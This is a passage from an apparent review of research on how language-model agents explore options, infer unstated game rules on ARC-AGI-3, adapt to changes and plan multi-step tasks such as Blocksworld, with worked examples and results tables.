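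DORA had the best or joint best score in 15 of 20 comparisons across five sets of games and four models with up to 70 billion parameters. Some of its leads were tiny, and it never came first in Jericho, a set of long text adventures in which every method scored below 6%. Llama did worse when a program drew at random from the same lists of actions than when it had no list, so the scoring matters. But the score measures how natural an action seems to the model, not how much the agent would learn from it. UCB's bonus, by contrast, depends directly on how little the agent has tried an option.

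DORA needs the probability of every word, which most commercial models don't provide. Developers can also train models to explore.

### How names affect choices

The names of the options don't affect UCB's choices. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how much they affect the choices of language models. The three options gave 75, 50 and 25 points on average, and sometimes had names that suggested which was best. In a farming version, for example, the fields could be called Productive Grassland, Rocky Hills and Arid Desert. In the misleading condition, the best and worst options swapped names.

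The table gives results for a version about recommending clothes, in which each option gave the same reward every time. Regret runs from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). Random choices would score 0.5, and UCB scored 0.15.

| Names | Qwen3-32B: helpful, misleading | OLMo 3.1 32B: helpful, misleading | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: helpful, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
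| Ranks ("Highest") | 0.01, 0.90 | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.15, 0.22 |
| Real-world knowledge | 0.04, 0.86 | 0.07, 0.91 | 0.07, 0.56 |
| Adjectives ("Phenomenal") | 0.10, 0.34 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.15, 0.15 |
| Random letters and digits | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Starting with the option called "Highest" is sensible. But once it has yielded 25 points, the agent should try each of the other options once, because it doesn't know whether they yield more. OLMo never did this, whereas Gemini usually did, except when the names drew on real-world knowledge about clothes and the prompt described the user's tastes and the climate. Austin and colleagues suggest that models may rely more on names as tasks become more complex.

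The models also explored much more when the rewards were negative. Subtracting 100 from every reward, so that the three options gave −25, −50 and −75, had this effect even though it doesn't change which option is best or by how much. In a separate test, the researchers forced the first choice and varied its reward from −2 to 2. Qwen3 and OLMo were far more likely to switch after a negative reward, as if they counted any positive reward as a success.

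Warning the models that names might be misleading increased exploration slightly, and adding "Make sure to explore" increased it a lot. Both prompts usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and raised it when the names were helpful. Each condition had only ten runs, and the size of the effect varied widely between models and versions.

In the last row of the table, Qwen3-32B and Gemini matched UCB when the option names were meaningless, which is evidence against a general failure to explore. But in this version each option gave the same reward every time, so trying each once was enough to find the best. GPT-4 had faced a harder problem, in which a good option can give poor rewards at first by chance. The prompt also followed the successful design from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, which included a summary of the history.

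Results for small models are mixed. *TextBandit* (2025) had models answer without written reasoning. Qwen3-4B chose the best option 89.2% of the time, while the larger Qwen3-8B did so 37.5% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 31.6%. *TextBandit* also reports that models often tried to exploit whichever option they had happened to choose first.

### Traps

An agent can easily try five buttons one by one, but in most searches it can test only a small part of what is possible and has to decide where to look. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) built three such tasks, each with a trap that gives early rewards but no later improvement. An agent's score is the best result it finds, as a share of the best possible result.

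- **Hills.** The agent picks numbers between 0 and 10 and sees the height of a hidden curve at each. The curve has seven low hills and one narrow peak at least four times as high.
- **Tree.** The agent uncovers the rewards in a branching tree, moving outward from the root. Three branches start well and then hardly improve, and three start badly but lead to the highest rewards.
- **Formula.** The agent sets 15 switches and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions are met. Eighty of these are copies of the same condition, which requires four particular switches to be set correctly. The other conditions say nothing about those four switches.

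In the formula task, small changes to a decent setting can steadily satisfy more of the 40 other conditions without ever satisfying the one that is repeated 80 times. A random setting satisfies the repeated condition one time in 16, so at least one of 18 random tries would satisfy it about 69% of the time.

For each task, the researchers wrote a rule of a few lines. On the hills, the rule spreads 80% of its tries over the whole range and makes the rest near the best point so far. In the tree, it picks the next place at random, favouring places next to high rewards. For the formula, it makes random tries for half the budget and then changes one switch at a time. The table shows average scores with 36 tries.

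| | Hills | Tree | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

GPT-5 scored low in the tree, but it ran with the least possible reasoning. More reasoning might not have helped, since it made GPT-5-mini worse on all three tasks. The researchers also knew about the traps when they wrote their rules, and an agent that follows a promising branch to its end would do better in a tree where early rewards are a good guide to later ones. These caveats explain less well why the models gained less than the rules from extra tries. In its transcripts, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, enters a branch and follows it to the end, regardless of the rewards along the way.

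JafariRaviz and colleagues then divided 48 tries among several independent runs and kept the best result. An ideal agent would gain nothing from this, because a single run could make the same tries and learn from all of them. The models usually scored higher this way. GPT-5's tree score rose from 0.63 in one run to 0.94 in four runs of 12 tries, close to the simple rule's 0.96.

Several short runs can beat one long run because a model that has committed to a branch wastes most of its remaining tries, while a fresh run may commit to a better one. If *q* is the chance that a short run succeeds, at least one of *p* independent short runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^p. Suppose a run of 12 tries succeeds 40% of the time and a run of 48 tries succeeds 55% of the time. With four short runs, which use the same total number of tries as the long run, at least one would succeed 87% of the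 time. The gain disappears if a model makes good use of a long run, and GPT-5 gained nothing from four runs on the formula task (0.78 with one run and 0.76 with four).

The second remedy was to replace the transcript with a summary at intervals. The researchers tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B, whose best scores with summaries were 0.62 on the hills (up from 0.33), 0.82 in the tree (from 0.71) and 0.66 on the formula (from 0.45). They suspected that a long transcript misleads the model. But besides shortening the transcript, the summaries on the hills identified the stretches that the model had not yet explored and included a question about whether it might be stuck, so the improvement may have come from these hints.

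Early commitment also appears in longer tasks. *OdysseyArena* (2026) is a set of interactive tasks in which agents have to discover how the environment works. Its manual analysis of 47 Gemini 3 Pro Preview failures found that in 38 of them, the model had settled on a poor strategy without systematically testing alternatives. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) suggests a cause: developers usually optimise agents to finish a task in as few steps as possible, which gives them little reason to explore.

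### Meaning to explore

A model that keeps choosing options similar to those it has already tried may not be attempting to explore, or it may be attempting to and failing. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, tried to distinguish these explanations using simulated laboratory work. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7, all recent models when the study appeared in September. In one of seven tasks, the model had to find the best of 1,728 combinations of base, solvent, temperature and other conditions for a chemical reaction. It chose experiments in ten batches of five, and a program looked up the published results.

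The language models were compared with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to predict the result of every untested combination and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. A rule such as UCB then picks the next batch. No version of the language models clearly beat the average of the Bayesian methods across the seven tasks, although they did better on some tasks.

The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning. Akke and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to rate how strongly each text expressed an intention to explore, then compared the ratings with three measures of the batch that followed: how much its combinations differed from everything tested before, how rarely their ingredients had appeared in earlier tests, and how many ingredients were new. After adjusting for exploration being easier early on, they found no correlation with the first two measures and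 only a weak one with the third. The measures are proxies for how much a model learned, which nobody can observe directly.

Akke and colleagues believe the models do intend to explore, because they choose the experiments they describe as exploratory. But these experiments are close to ones already listed in the prompt, a tendency the researchers call context-stickiness. Telling the models to consider every candidate and to reduce uncertainty changed none of the measures. By contrast, an instruction to explore worked in *Semantic Bandits*, probably because it is easy to see which of three options is untried. With 1,728 combinations, the model has to work out which ones it knows least about.

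Giving the models a statistical tool that estimates uncertainty partly helped. When the researchers also removed the table of past results from the prompt, the models favoured uncertain combinations about as much as Thompson sampling does. They conclude that seeing the past results causes the stickiness. But the tool may instead have been making most of the decisions, because without the table the models could learn about past results only through the tool's rankings. Removing the table had no clear effect on overall scores.

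The study also reports that models overreact to new data. An agent that follows Bayes' rule can't expect its next result to raise a belief, or to lower it. If it expected the next batch to make a solvent look better, it should already think better of the solvent. So if an agent's strong beliefs regularly weaken after later results, it must have raised them too far.

A second check compares how far an agent's beliefs move with how much its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities, and uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Suppose an agent thinks two solvents are equally likely to be better, and a good result for one moves its probabilities to 80% and 20%. The movement is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and uncertainty also falls by 0.18, from 0.50 to 0.32. If the next result moves the probabilities back to 50% each, the total movement is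 0.36, but uncertainty is back to 0.50. This can occasionally happen to a perfectly rational agent, but on average its movement must equal its reduction in uncertainty.

The models failed both checks at every step. Their beliefs moved more than their uncertainty fell, and strong beliefs tended to weaken later. The largest changes came after the first batch, when the models mostly abandoned their initial expectations. A model that overreacts to one good result will keep searching around it, which is consistent with the lack of exploration.

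GPT-5-mini estimated these beliefs from the models' reasoning, and errors in its estimates would look like swings in belief. Akke and colleagues corrected for these errors and confirmed that the correction works on a simulated rational agent. The correction assumes that errors at one step are unrelated to errors at the next, which may not be true when the same model reads similar texts at both steps.

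Gupta and colleagues had earlier concluded nearly the opposite, that models ignore experimental results, because shuffling the results in the prompt hardly affected performance. Akke and colleagues reply that the shuffled prompt still listed the same combinations. A model that stays close to whatever is listed would search much the same area with or without the shuffling.

### Trying something new or checking again

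When results are noisy, an agent can use its next test to try a new candidate or repeat an old one. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) measured this choice in October with some of the newest models tested on exploration so far. Each candidate is a four-letter string that stands for a protein variant, and only 7% of the 160,000 candidates work at all. The agent gets 60 measurements, each with an error of about 7%, and then names the candidate it thinks is best. Requests to measure candidates that don't work are rejected without using up a measurement, unless the agent makes several in a row.

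The tests used an artificial set of values and real data for two proteins, with the letters scrambled so that models couldn't rely on memorized data. The models had no tools, and their only memory was the record of past orders and readings in each prompt. The simple rule in the table tries one-letter changes to its best candidate and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round.

| | Artificial: share of re-tests | Artificial: value of final pick | Protein GB1: share of re-tests | Protein GB1: value of final pick |
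|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |

The best possible value is 8.76 in both cases. On the artificial values, every model did worse than the rule. The gaps are small, though, and the comparison favours the rule, because the researchers chose its number of re-tests afterwards, based on what had worked best. On GB1, GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher than the rule, but the lead could be chance. On the second protein, the two were about level. So a recent model without any tools can explore about as well as a simple rule, at least on some problems.

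Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 re-tested candidates far too often. On GB1, DeepSeek measured an average of only 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements. Karim and Keon tried three aids to find out why. Neither a table of each candidate's average reading nor an explanation of how the values were built changed the share of re-tests by more than five percentage points. A list of untried candidates reduced re-testing in all three models, and on GB1 it closed most of the gap between the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek and those of the simple rule. These models had been re-testing largely because they couldn't come up with new candidates that would work.

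This may also explain why summaries helped in *Failing to Explore* but the table of averages didn't here. Like the list of candidates, those summaries pointed to places the model hadn't tried, while the table only organised results the model already had.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. It explored about as well as the simple rule on the artificial values but often picked its winner after a single reading, which might have been lucky. Karim and Keon replayed its runs, replacing the last round of orders with re-tests of its top candidates. This recovered only about a quarter of the loss from picking the wrong candidate, which suggests that an agent needs to check promising results throughout the search.

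## Learning unstated rules and adapting to change

In nearly all the tests so far, the agent was told what it could do and what counted as success. Someone playing an unfamiliar video game without a manual has to work out both. They press a few buttons, see what moves, form a theory of how the game works and revise it when something unexpected happens.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this with 135 small games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. The game does not advance until the agent acts. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a model learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but not how to win.

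In a hypothetical game, the fourth key moves a blue block one cell to the right, grey cells stop it, and the level ends when the block covers a red outline. A player has to discover that the blue cells form one object, that the key moves it and that grey cells are walls. The goal is the hardest part to discover because nothing confirms it until the level ends.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine new mechanics with earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so a model can't rely on suggestive names, as some models did in *Semantic Bandits*. They also designed every level except the introductory ones so that random play should solve it no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

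The games come in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games, which are deliberately easier. The foundation keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and another 55 fully private games for its competition. A score on the public set is therefore weak evidence of how a system would do on the others, especially if its developers studied the public games while building it.

### How the score works

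An agent's score for a level depends on how many actions it needed compared with people playing the game for the first time. If *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the agent's number of actions,

level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Only moves in the game count as actions. Reasoning and running other software are free. If people need 20 actions and the agent needs 25, it scores (20 ÷ 25)² = 0.64. With 40 actions, it scores 0.25. The maximum stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the paper's own text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 1.15.)

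A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. Here is an invented game with six levels.

| Level (= weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 35 | stopped at 175 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 50 | not reached | 0 | 0 |

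The weights add up to 21, so the agent scores 5.92 ÷ 21 = 28%, although it finished four of the six levels. Official tests stop an agent once it has used five times as many actions as people need, so level 5 ended at 175 actions. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10 ÷ 21 = 48% here. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

The foundation set the human baselines by testing 458 members of the public in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

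The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. In its table for the public set, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players who tried one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, whereas an agent that scores 100% has matched the typical successful player throughout.

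Neither the players nor the models were told to save moves. The players' bonus depended only on solving games, and the models aren't told how they will be scored. Both might take fewer actions if asked to.

### Scores during 2026

The table shows results on the semi-private games. The foundation's own standard harness works the same way for all models. In September, the foundation added the provider adapter, which uses features that a model's developer offers for long tasks.

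| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| By December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

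The last three rows come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, an account of the results that the foundation released on 4 December.

In spring, the strongest models could hardly play these games. By autumn, the best models completed most of them on the standard harness, and with the adapter they made almost no mistakes that lowered their score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. That figure presumably comes from runs with the adapter, since such play would earn an overall score far above 62.7%.

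GPT-6 Astra turned what it saw into compact rules. In one game, it kept a shorthand record of the current level, the direction of a central hub and the lengths of the mechanisms attached to it, and noted which control performed each operation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, called this a vindication. But Marcus (2026) also wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the key unknown was how robust the ability is, and he expected trouble with open-ended tasks. ARC Prize partly agrees, noting that its games, unlike most of the real world, are deterministic and have fixed goals.

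### What the model remembers between moves

Memory explains most of the large gap between the two columns. OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games even though it had finished much longer commercial games such as *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to two features of the standard harness.

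After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could still see its earlier moves and the short notes in its replies. Baldelli and colleagues found the same weakness in Hangman, where models lost track of their secret word once their reasoning was deleted.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 frames fit. The sixth level of one public game takes people about 50 actions. By the end of a level that long, the conversation would no longer include the level's first frames or the messages from the five earlier levels.

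OpenAI changed both features. It kept the private reasoning from move to move, and it used compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. OpenAI doesn't give a score for each change alone, so it is unclear which mattered more.

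ARC Prize's provider adapter uses the same two ideas. Its results for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, at different levels of reasoning effort, support OpenAI's explanation.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
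| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard harness, more reasoning per move helped a great deal. It also made the test cheaper to run, because the model solved games in fewer moves. With the adapter, extra reasoning made almost no difference. A model that keeps its conclusions seems to need less reasoning per move than one that has to reconstruct them.

The games reveal mistakes quickly, which may explain why this result differs from the finding by Laban and colleagues that models get lost in long conversations by building on their own early mistakes. If the model thinks that a key moves the block left and the block goes right, the next frame shows the error, whereas a simulated user who supplies one requirement at a time may never point out that an earlier answer was wrong.

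### Writing the rules as a program

A model can also store what it has learned as a program instead of as notes. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness called Schema that works this way:

1. The model decides what the grid shows, such as which cells form an object and which of the object's properties matter.
2. It writes a program that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state.
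3. It tests the program against the recorded moves. If a prediction doesn't match what happened, it revises the program.
4. It uses the program to search for a sequence of actions that should reach the goal.
5. It carries out the plan in the real game and revises the program or the plan when the game does something unexpected.

In the invented game with the blue block, the program might contain the rule "key 4 moves the block one cell right" after six presses of the fourth key. On the seventh press, the block stays where it is, next to a grey cell. The program predicted a move, and because the games are deterministic, one failed prediction is enough to reject the rule. The model could add "unless the next cell is grey", but the new version has to reproduce the results of all seven presses. The model is filtering possible rules the way an asker in Twenty Questions filters possible items.

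Planning inside the program also helps under this scoring system because an agent can try thousands of moves there without using an action, then play only the shortest successful sequence. It needs moves in the real game only to learn and to carry out the plan. But a program that predicts every move correctly can still be useless for planning if the model has misidentified what ends the level. Finishing an early level helps because the model can observe what happened just before the level ended.

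With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 99.0%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this gives three results on the same set of games:

| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games |
|---|---|
| Standard | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept, with compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

The last figure isn't quite comparable with the others. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 and kept the better score. For the reruns, they gave GPT-5.6 Sol a higher reasoning setting and replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Fable 5. Keeping the better score raises the average even if the model and setting stay the same. If a system scored 50 on a game half the time and 100 the other half, it would average 75 over single runs and 87.5 with the rerun rule. This effect is far too small to explain the gap between 38% and 95%, but it could matter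 to the difference between 95% and a perfect score.

Similar methods also work on games that developers can't study in advance. In the foundation's 2026 competition, entries ran without internet access on limited hardware, which excluded the commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Its agents test ideas about the rules with short batches of actions. They save confirmed rules, ruled-out ideas and useful scripts in files, which remain available after the conversation has grown too long to keep. The entry scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, which does not rank entries on the 25 public games.

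Frieder credits the combination of many parts of the system, including the model's training and the engineering that let it run fast enough. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%. An earlier entry from the team also let the model write code while playing, but according to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-designed tools made results worse. The team attributed its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images.

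### What a harness contributes

When GPT-6 Astra's results came out, Constantin (2026) argued in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that its 99.9% score came more from the harness, the software around the model, than from the model itself. The foundation had originally given a similar reason for refusing to use elaborate harnesses in its official tests. It wants to measure how well an AI system handles a new problem, not how much human thought went into preparing the system for it.

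As an extreme example, the foundation published a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players, so a model inside it contributes nothing to the score.

Its other evidence is less clear. The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on all the public games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But the paper doesn't list the game with the 97.1% score among the three the researchers used, so the harness seems to have worked on some new games and not others. The 97.1% score also shows that the model could read the grid and play well once it had a suitable method.

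OpenAI objects that the standard harness removes a model's earlier reasoning. Its models learn to solve long tasks with that reasoning available, and they have it when people use them in ChatGPT or Codex. The human testers could also remember what they had just been thinking. Keeping a model's own reasoning gives it no information about the games, unlike replaying a person's moves.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, largely accepted this. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he considers settings fair if they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less even, but found this acceptable if the settings and costs are reported clearly. The foundation now publishes both scores.

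Comparisons between companies can also mislead when the scores come from different test sets. The Decoder wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's settings, had beaten Claude Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2%. OpenAI's figure is for the public games. Claude's appears to be for the harder semi-private ones, since the same article says Claude's score quadrupled the previous record of 7.8%. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost twice as high on the public set as on the semi-private one, so we can't tell from these two percentages which model was better.

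Scores depend on both the model and the harness. With its reasoning kept and compaction on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the harder ones with essentially the same features, and 62.7% without them. These features let a strong model use an ability it already has, but they do much less for a weaker one.

Schema is a harder case because it contains a general method that a person devised: describe the objects, write down the rules, test them, then plan. A score with Schema can't show whether a model would think of this method unaided. But who thought of it doesn't matter if the aim is to find out whether an AI system can learn a new game, as long as the method works on games its designers haven't seen. The foundation expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside the models. It gives the example of written reasoning, which began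 as a prompting technique and later became part of how OpenAI trained o1.

The standard score is still worth keeping because it also measures how well a model takes notes for itself, which is useful whenever a task outgrows the available memory. The harness carries a model's whole visible reply to the next move, so a model can avoid much of the memory loss by writing down what it will need. Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% shows that this can work well. Note-taking is a different skill from working out the rules, though, and Gemini 4 Argon's two scores, 49.8% and 97.5%, suggest that a model can be much better at one than the other.

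### When something the agent knows stops being true

In ARC-AGI-3, a new level may introduce a new kind of object, but the designers intend later levels to build on earlier lessons rather than overturn them. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how quickly an agent gives up a belief that used to be correct.

Since the 1940s, psychologists have used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to study how people learn an unstated rule and adapt when it changes. The player sorts cards by colour, shape or number, and is told only whether each choice was right. After a run of correct choices, the rule changes without warning. Players who keep sorting by the old rule make perseverative errors. A reversal test similarly swaps the payoffs of a good option and a bad one partway through a bandit task.

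Simple algorithms provide a standard for such tests, though their performance varies widely. Suppose button A pays off 80% of the time and button B 20%, and these rates swap after an agent has pressed A 50 times, with 40 successes. If the agent judges A by its overall success rate, it will need about 50 more presses before that rate falls to 50%. UCB, the bandit rule from the previous section that adds a bonus for rarely tried options, does no better. With C = 1 and ten earlier tries of B, two of them successful, it would typically press A about 80 more times before returning to B. Both methods give old results the same weight as new ones, which is right only if the payoff rates stay the same.

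A common remedy is to give recent results more weight:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (latest reward − old estimate)

With α = 0.1, an estimate of 80% falls below 50% after about seven presses of the button that now pays 20%. The disadvantage is that chance keeps moving the estimate by around nine percentage points in either direction, even if the payoffs stay the same for thousands of rounds.

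Bayes' rule can do better if the agent knows how often changes happen. Let *b* be its belief that A is currently the better button, and suppose it knows the two payoff rates and that the buttons swap with probability *h* before each press. After using the latest result to update *b*, it allows for a possible swap:

b_next = (1 − h) · b + h · (1 − b)

A failure is four times as likely from the worse button as from the better one (80% against 20%), so each failure divides the odds in favour of A by four. With *h* = 2% and a starting belief of 97%, three failures in a row have this effect:

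| Failures in a row | Belief that A is the better button |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 31% |

The agent should therefore ignore one or two failures and switch after the third, because the chance that three presses of the better button all fail is below 1% if nothing has changed. An agent that had ruled out any change would take about 50 presses to doubt A, because after 40 successes and 10 failures it would need to see 30 more failures than successes.

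How quickly an agent should adapt depends on how often its environment changes, and a test that always includes a change will favour agents that switch too readily. A model that abandons its choice after every failure would react almost at once when the payoffs were swapped, but would lose rewards whenever they stayed the same. A fair test needs some runs without a change, to measure false alarms as well as slow reactions.

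An agent also has to detect the change. If the option it is using gets worse, its rewards fall, but it can discover that an abandoned option has improved only by trying it again. GPT-4's failure to return to neglected buttons, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues observed, would be especially harmful here. UCB does return to neglected options, but less and less often, so it also becomes slower to detect improvements as a run goes on.

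Findings from fixed environments suggest different responses to change. The "stubborn" players in Guiomar and colleagues' button game would adapt slowly to a reversal, while the "forgetful" ones would adapt quickly. Akke and colleagues reported overreaction to new results, which is a fault when the chemistry stays the same but could look like flexibility in a reversal test.

The memory that helps so much in ARC-AGI-3 could become a disadvantage if the rules change. A file that lists an idea as ruled out saves an agent from testing it twice, but after a change it could keep the agent from testing an idea that is now correct. A summary of a long conversation carries the same risk, because it may keep a conclusion but omit the observations behind it and when the agent made them.

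A change in the rules also causes problems for an agent that writes them as a program. When a prediction fails in a deterministic game, the agent can look for one program that fits the whole history. After a real change, the program needs a condition such as "from move 60 onwards", because no fixed set of rules will fit the observations from both before and after. If results are also noisy, the agent can't tell from one failed prediction whether its rule was always wrong, has stopped being true, or is still right and the failure was due to chance. It may learn more by repeating the same action a few times than by rewriting the program straight away.

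## Planning ahead and sustaining a long task

An agent that knows the rules still has to choose a sequence of actions. It can write out the whole plan before it starts, or plan a few steps, act, look at the result and plan again. A complete plan is enough only if every action does what the agent expects.

*PlanU* (2025) uses a block-stacking task in which each action has a 20% chance of failing and leaving the blocks where they were. An agent that carries out an eight-step plan without checking the results will succeed in 0.8⁸ = 17% of attempts. An agent that checks after each action and repeats the failures eventually succeeds, after ten actions on average. In the experiments, methods that allowed for failed actions did better than methods that ignored them, but only small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, were tested.

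### How small errors add up

If a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

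If a model makes a tenth as many errors per step, it can complete tasks ten times as long. On a ten-step test, this improvement looks modest because the success rate rises only from 90% to 99%.

An agent is more likely to finish a long task if it can recover from its errors. If it makes an error on 1% of its steps but notices nine out of ten of them and redoes those steps, only about 0.1% of steps end up wrong, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. To recover, the agent needs some sign that a step went wrong and a way to undo the damage. Some mistakes, such as deleting a file that had no backup, can't be undone as easily as rerunning a failed test, or at all.

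Errors may also make further errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models the plan and the facts, so that they only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. Models made more mistakes when the researchers planted errors in earlier turns, and increasing model size alone didn't prevent this. Reasoning models mostly avoided the effect, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps.

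### Stacking blocks

Blocksworld has been a standard planning test for decades. The player rearranges lettered blocks into a goal position with four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. Under the usual instructions for language models, which *ARBOR* (2026) reprints, the player can hold only one block at a time and can move a block only if nothing is on top of it.

A classic example shows why this needs lookahead. Block C sits on A, B stands alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting B on C first satisfies half the goal but is a mistake, because A is still stuck under C. The player then has to take B off again and needs ten actions in total, compared with six for a player who starts by moving C to the table.

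In 2023, Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues turned such problems into *PlanBench*, a test for language models. GPT-4 wrote a correct plan for about a third of 600 problems with three to five blocks. The researchers then gave the actions and relations unrelated names, such as "attack" for picking up a block. This left the structure of the puzzles unchanged and would not affect a conventional planning program, but GPT-4 now solved under 5%.

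Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. It solved only 24% of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, and it correctly identified impossible goals only 27% of the time.

By 2025 the best models could handle harder problems. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested models on 360 tasks from the domains of an international planning competition. GPT-5 solved 205 without tools, and LAMA, a strong conventional planner, solved 204. Scrambling the names in the tasks still lowered the performance of every language model, though by less than it had for older ones.

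Papers still cite old results after newer models have replaced the ones tested. *Search, Fail, Recover* (July 2026) says standard models reliably fail beyond a few blocks, but the studies it cites for this date from 2023 and 2024. Its explanation of the difficulty is still useful. A model has to keep an accurate picture of the blocks over many dependent steps, and recover when one of its moves puts a necessary condition out of reach.

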